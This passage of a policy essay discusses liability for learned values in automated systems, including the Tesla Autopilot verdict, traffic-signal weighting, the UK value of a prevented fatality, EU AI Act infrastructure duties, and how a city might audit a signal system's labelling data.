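In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami decided *Benavides v. Tesla*, a case that shows how a court can divide fault between a driver and a company. In 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla in Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on. McGee dropped a phone and reached down for it. The car went through a junction at the end of the road and hit a parked vehicle and the two people beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo.

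The jury put 67% of the fault on the driver, McGee, and 33% on Tesla. It assessed the victims' losses at about $129 million, so Tesla's share was roughly $43 million. It also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter, bringing the company's total to about $243 million. Tesla said in 2025 that it would appeal, and the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026.

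The victims' lawyers argued that Tesla had let people use Autopilot on roads it wasn't designed for, had done too little to keep drivers attentive, and had led them to overestimate what the system could do. Learned values were not at issue, so nobody had to establish whose driving or ratings the system had learned from. The case is still useful because McGee admitted being distracted, and the jury held Tesla partly responsible for making that distraction more likely or more dangerous. Elish's examples lacked this division of responsibility between driver and company.

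McGee's case is a poor guide to robotaxis because a supervised system always has a driver to share the blame. Britain's Act wouldn't have given McGee immunity, since it doesn't treat a car as driving itself if a person is supposed to monitor the road and be ready to step in.

### Testing conduct or examining the data

These rules nearly all test what a car does, and reach its training data only in special circumstances.

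| Rules | Who answers | Standard | How far they reach into training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great Britain (not yet in force) | Self-driving entity, plus an operator if nobody on board can drive | As safe as careful and competent drivers (draft) | Draft principle on data from drivers; government can demand information |
| Germany | Keeper pays victims; manufacturer vouches for the design | Traffic law, and little added danger compared with local traffic | Authority can inspect software and algorithms |
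| UN regulation (not yet in force) | Manufacturer | At least as safe as a competent and careful driver | Possibly through the safety case |
| EU product liability | Manufacturers, including software developers | The safety people are entitled to expect | Court can order disclosure to an injured person |
| US federal law | Manufacturer | Equipment standards and no safety defects | Possibly during an investigation |
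| California traffic notices | Manufacturer | Traffic law | None |

There are good reasons for the law to concentrate on how a car behaves. Pedestrians care whether the car stops, and a car that learned from a perfectly representative panel can still fail to stop. Testing behaviour also catches values that came from somewhere other than the labels, such as a base model or an engineer's scoring formula. And it spares officials from deciding whose opinions are acceptable for training a car, a decision many people would not want a government to make.

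But an official can test only a limited number of situations, and has to know which to choose. In the robotaxi case, simulating a crossing in the second city would have revealed the late braking at once. If the developer had been required to file its raters' location and instructions with its application, the official would have seen that the raters were in a city where pedestrians wait and were instructed to deduct a point for needless braking, and would have known to run that test first. None of these rules clearly requires a company to file that information in advance or to publish it.

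## What operators of traffic, power and water systems must answer for

Software may decide how long people wait at traffic signals. When power and water companies can't supply everyone, they decide who goes without. These choices depend on weights, numbers that set how much one person's loss counts against another's. Engineers can choose the weights, a public survey can supply them, or a model can learn them from labelled preferences.

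### How to value a pedestrian's time

Suppose a signal on a main road stops traffic for $r$ seconds in every cycle of $C$ seconds so that people can cross. A shorter cycle saves pedestrians some waiting but stops vehicles more often. The weighted delay per hour is roughly

$$D = w_v\,\frac{q r^2}{2C(1-y)} + w_p\,\frac{\lambda C}{2}$$

Here $q$ vehicles and $\lambda$ pedestrians arrive each hour, and $y$ is the share of the road's capacity that the traffic would use if it never had to stop. The weights $w_v$ and $w_p$ set how much a second's delay to a vehicle and to a pedestrian counts. The second term assumes that pedestrians arrive at random, so they wait half a cycle on average.

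The best cycle depends on the ratio of the two weights. With 1,200 vehicles and 100 pedestrians an hour, a 20-second stop and traffic at a third of capacity, the results are:

| Weight of a pedestrian's second, relative to a vehicle's | Best cycle | Average wait for a pedestrian | Average delay to a vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 120 s | 60 s | 2.5 s |
| 1 | 85 s | 42 s | 3.5 s |
| 2 | 60 s | 30 s | 5.0 s |

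Weighting all vehicles equally is a value judgement, though an engineer may think it neutral, because it counts a bus with 40 passengers the same as a car with one person in it. A road authority could instead ask residents how many seconds of delay to drivers they would accept to save a pedestrian one second. A developer could also show people pairs of simulated crossings, ask which works better, and fit the weights to their answers. People would not have to name a number, but their answers might imply one that surprises some of them.

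Suppose a grid operator has to cut off one of two districts for two hours, and each has 10,000 homes that use the same amount of power. An engineer might protect the lines that serve hospitals and rotate the cuts among the rest. A survey might find that households in the richer district would pay £12 each to avoid the cut, while those in the poorer one would pay £6. Cutting off the poorer district would appear to cost £60,000 instead of £120,000, so an operator who minimised that cost would cut it off in every shortage. Its residents may need power just as much but have less money to spend on it.

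Labellers comparing the two districts might protect whichever has more people who depend on medical equipment at home, but only if the requester had included that information in the descriptions. A water company deciding where to reduce pressure in a drought would face the same problem.

It is unclear whether any deployed traffic, power or water system learns its weights from labelled preferences. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, an online guide to the EU's AI Act, mentions signal control that gives some road users priority over others, but doesn't explain how those priorities are set. By contrast, the UK government has used a survey-based weight for decades.

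### A published price for preventing a death

The UK's value of a prevented fatality is the amount the government considers it worth spending to prevent one death. Transport officials use it when deciding whether a safer junction is worth its cost. The Regulatory Policy Committee's *How should government choose between different life saving policy options* (2025) describes it as the value to society of a small change in the probability of a fatality. If 100,000 people would each pay £20 to reduce their risk of dying by 1 in 100,000, together they would pay £2 million to prevent one death on average, so the value would be £2 million.

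Officials did not always ask the public how to value a death. According to *The development of road and rail transport safety valuation* (Jones-Lee and Spackman, 2013), estimates in the 1950s counted what a victim would have produced, minus what they would have consumed. This could make a retired person's death look like a saving, so a researcher later added £5,000 for pain and grief to keep every value positive.

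The transport department commissioned a national survey in 1982, which produced 1,103 usable interviews. Over a third of those willing to pay anything gave the same amount for a large reduction in risk as for a small one. A reviewer calculated a figure of about £890,000 from the survey's median but recommended £500,000, mainly because a higher figure would have given safety more weight relative to faster traffic. The department adopted £500,000 in 1988. Officials' existing priorities therefore helped set a figure that was meant to come from the public's answers.

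The current figure comes from 167 interviews in Newcastle, York, Brighton and Bangor in 1997. People struggle to put a price on tiny risks, so the researchers linked two easier questions. They first described an injury that meant two weeks in hospital and 18 months of recovery, and asked each person how much they would pay for a complete cure and how much compensation they would want for suffering it. From these answers they calculated $m_X$, the value of avoiding the injury.

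Each person then imagined choosing between two treatments after a road accident. One would leave them with that injury and had a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing them. The other would restore their health within days but had a higher chance, $p$, of killing them. The researchers found the $p$ at which the person could not choose between the treatments, and calculated the value of avoiding death as

$$m_D = m_X \times \frac{1 - 0.001}{p - 0.001}$$

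For someone with an $m_X$ of £10,000 and a $p$ of 1.1%, this gives about £1 million. A $p$ of 0.2% would give about £10 million. Small differences in people's answers to a difficult question can therefore change the result tenfold.

The average value was between £2.7 million and £3.0 million, depending on a technical assumption, but the median was under £0.5 million. One person's answers implied a value above £235 million. Since the average covered at most 151 people, that person added at least £1.5 million to it. The researchers had already left out 16 people who would accept no extra risk of death, because their answers implied an infinite value. Dropping the two highest values reduced the average to between £1.0 million and £1.3 million. The researchers advised that any value from £0.75 million to £1.25 million would fit the findings, and the department chose the midpoint, £1 million.

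### The dispute over the survey

Thomas argues in *Lessons from political opinion polls* that the survey needed at least 2,000 to 3,000 people, and that the official figure is less than a quarter of what it should be. Thomas and Waddington (2019) say in *Fallacies in criticisms of the J-value* that the survey's own data show the method is invalid. They promote a rival method, the J-value, which compares the cost of a safety measure with the life expectancy it adds.

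The researchers checked the survey's result by repeating the calculation, going through a milder injury first, which should have produced about the same value. The averages were about eight times as high, or 60–70% higher after the researchers dropped 15 extreme answers. Jones-Lee and Spackman call this disappointing but not grossly unreasonable. They explain that the sample was small partly because of the budget and partly because members of the research team did the interviews themselves so they could answer people's questions.

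*Response to 'Testing the validity of the "value of prevented fatality"'* (Chilton, Covey and colleagues, 2015) defended the survey, but Thomas and Waddington say that critics have since refuted the defence. Two of the survey's researchers later helped to write *A scoping study on the valuation of risks to life and health* (Chilton, Jones-Lee and colleagues) for the UK's safety regulator. The report describes the 1997 sample as very small, with 135 usable respondents after trimming, and recommends a new survey. It still favours linking two questions, with improvements.

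The critics seem right that 167 people were too few. A larger sample would have given a more precise average, but researchers and officials would still have had to choose whether to use the average or the median, and whether to drop the £235 million answer. Those choices could move the figure from under half a million pounds to almost £3 million, so it would be misleading to call the result simply the public's own valuation.

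### Who answers for the figure

The Department for Transport publishes the figure and ministers have had to explain it to Parliament, while the 167 people who took part in the survey don't have to defend it. A written answer in Hansard (1999) gave the first value after the survey as £1,047,240, made up of £686,620 for "human costs", £360,000 for lost output and £620 for medical and ambulance costs. In another answer, in Hansard (2002), a minister said that the department used £1.14 million for both road and rail, and that final decisions also depended on criteria such as the environment and accessibility.

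The figure had reached £1.83 million by 2016, mostly because the Department for Transport raises it for inflation and economic growth. TRL's *Improving Our Understanding of Cost of Injuries on the Road* reports that the method for measuring willingness to pay has not changed since 1997. The department's *Transport appraisal review* aimed to establish whether the department still has confidence in its wider guidance, with results due by February 2026.

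This weight has lasted a long time despite its weak support. But because it was published, critics could find the sample size, recalculate the results and press the department for a better survey. People affected by a signal system that learned its weights could do none of this unless its operator published the weights and how the supplier obtained them.

### What the EU will require

The AI Act classes some infrastructure systems as high-risk, which creates duties for the company that develops the system and the operator that uses it. Point 2 of Annex III covers safety components used in managing and operating critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. The European Commission's guide gives examples, based on guidelines that are still in draft.

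| Sector | High-risk | Not high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Road traffic | Adjusting traffic lights to suit the traffic | Analysing traffic without changing the signals |
| Water | Monitoring water pressure | No example |
| Gas | No example | Predicting when pipelines need maintenance |
| Heating | No example | Robots that patrol a plant and only detect problems |
| Electricity | Detecting anomalies to support decisions about load or shutdowns | Forecasting demand, or warning staff of a likely outage |

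Software that ranks districts for a power cut isn't among the examples, but it would probably count as high-risk because it supports decisions about load. A supplier might still argue that it only advises staff.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) narrowed the definition of a safety component. A component now has a safety function only if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Improving performance or efficiency doesn't count. The definition also covers any component whose failure endangers health and safety, so a signal controller whose failure would let vehicles and pedestrians go at the same time would qualify, even if its supplier said it existed only to keep traffic moving.

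The definition is based on danger, so it might not cover a system that distributes delays unfairly but safely. A crossing that makes people wait 60 seconds, for example, hasn't failed. But if the crossing's controller counts as high-risk for another reason, the Act's rules on data apply to it.

Article 10 contains the duties on bias, suitable data and labelling that don't yet bind carmakers directly. It also requires the developer to state what it assumes the data measure. That should lead the developer to ask whether drivers' ratings are a good measure of what a crossing should do. But Article 10 doesn't expressly require the labellers to resemble the people who will use the crossing.

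Article 26 gives the operator its own duties. The operator must follow the developer's instructions, put competent people in charge of oversight, monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months and report serious incidents. If it controls the system's input data, such as traffic counts, it must make sure they are relevant and representative.

The Act requires infrastructure operators to explain less to the public. Article 27 requires public bodies to assess how most high-risk systems could affect people's fundamental rights before using them, but exempts the systems in point 2. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions made using high-risk systems, with the same exemption. A household that repeatedly lost power because of a ranking would therefore have no right under this article to learn why. These exemptions are odd because people can hardly avoid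 the systems they cover.

None of these duties on high-risk systems applies yet. The 2026 regulation moved the starting date for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. A developer that has lawfully sold or put into use at least one unit of a model before then can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. The original Act set a final deadline of August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities. A city that buys a signal system in 2027 may therefore have to get much of this protection through its contract.

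### US guidance

US federal guidance on AI in infrastructure has been voluntary. In 2024, the Department of Homeland Security published a framework dividing responsibilities among cloud companies, AI developers, infrastructure operators and others. In December 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partner agencies in several countries published principles for using AI in operational technology, the computer systems that control physical equipment. The agencies advise operators to understand the risks, test the systems, keep people involved in important decisions and plan for failures.

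This advice is useful to an operator that fears an attack or a malfunction. It helps much less when a controller works reliably but has learned its priorities from the wrong people. An American city would need to ask about the labels itself, as a European city should.

### Checking a signal system before buying it

A European city might buy a signal-control system for 40 crossings. The supplier might have trained its model on the preferences of 300 people, who watched pairs of simulated crossings and chose the one that worked better. The model produces only signal timings, so the city can't give it a moral questionnaire, as researchers did with Delphi. The city would have to examine the training records and test the timings.

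The city should first ask who the labellers were and what the supplier told them. In 2018, Gebru and colleagues proposed the datasheet, a standard form that records how a dataset was made and what it is suitable for. CrowdWorkSheets, which Díaz and colleagues proposed in 2022, adds questions about how the dataset's developers chose, instructed and paid labellers, and how they handled disagreements between them. The AI Act gives buyers no general right to see the labelling documents that developers must keep for the authorities, so the city should request these records before signing a contract.

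Suppose the records show that the labellers match the city's population in age and sex, but that 270 of the 300 drive to work. The instructions told them to choose the crossing with "better flow". The match in age and sex would be falsely reassuring, because the instructions probably made many labellers think mainly about vehicles.

Next, the city should test the system on its own streets, by running it in a simulator with recorded traffic. At the crossing described earlier, the system chooses a cycle of 120 seconds. If it behaves as though it were minimising the weighted delay, the city can work out the ratio of the weights:

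$$\frac{w_p}{w_v} = \frac{q r^2}{\lambda C^2(1-y)} = 0.5$$

So the system gives a second of a pedestrian's time half the weight of a second of a vehicle's, even though the supplier may never have written that number down. Repeating the test at all 40 crossings would show whether the ratio is consistent. If it fell to 0.2 in one suburb, the city would need to find out why. The tests should also cover unusual times, such as the end of the school day, because the labellers may have seen only ordinary traffic.

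The city should then compare the results for different groups of people. Someone who takes 12 seconds to cross can set off up to 8 seconds after the traffic stops, and waits about 52 seconds on average. Someone who needs the full 20 seconds has to set off as soon as the traffic stops, and waits 60 seconds on average. The slower walker waits longer even though the software has no information about anyone's age or disability. The city should also calculate the delay per bus passenger, which an average per vehicle doesn't show.

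The 2026 regulation lets operators use sensitive personal data, such as health records, when that is strictly necessary to detect bias. The city wouldn't need such data here, because it can simulate different walking speeds. The city would still be wise to ask people who use walking sticks or wheelchairs to try some of the crossings, since they may notice problems the simulation leaves out.

The supplier should also disclose how often the labellers disagreed and how it combined their answers. Suppose they split 60 to 40 on average when one crossing was better for drivers and the other for pedestrians, but nearly all agreed when one crossing was better for everyone. An overall agreement rate or a majority vote on each pair would hide the split. A split like this suggests the city should ask residents, decide the matter itself and publish its reasons.

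These checks would cover only one version of the system. If the supplier retrained it on ratings from another country, a cycle of 120 seconds could become 150. The contract should therefore require notice before any retraining, details of the new labellers and instructions, and a repeat of the local tests. The city should be able to refuse an update or return to the previous version. It should also be able to set a maximum cycle length and the weight given to pedestrians, whatever the model has learned.

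The supplier should agree to keep the labelling records for as long as the system is in use, and to let the city show them to a regulator or a court. Otherwise the city might have to explain the signal timings to an injured pedestrian without knowing how they came about. Suppliers may reasonably refuse to disclose labellers' names, but the city needs to know the labellers' relevant circumstances and how they answered. The supplier can usually provide this without identifying anyone.

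If the supplier kept no records of its labellers, the city could still measure how long people wait, estimate how much weight the system gives their time, and ask a new panel of residents whether they agree with that weight. But it couldn't learn from these checks who the original labellers were, what the supplier told them, or whether it rejected people who disagreed. The city also couldn't tell whether a low weight on pedestrians' time came from the labellers' own views, the instructions, or the way the supplier merged the answers.

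The missing records would also make the tests less reliable, because the city wouldn't know which situations the labellers had never seen. If the city bought the system anyway, it should set the pedestrian weight itself and publish it. It would then have to defend the weight as its own decision, as ministers have had to defend the value of a prevented fatality.
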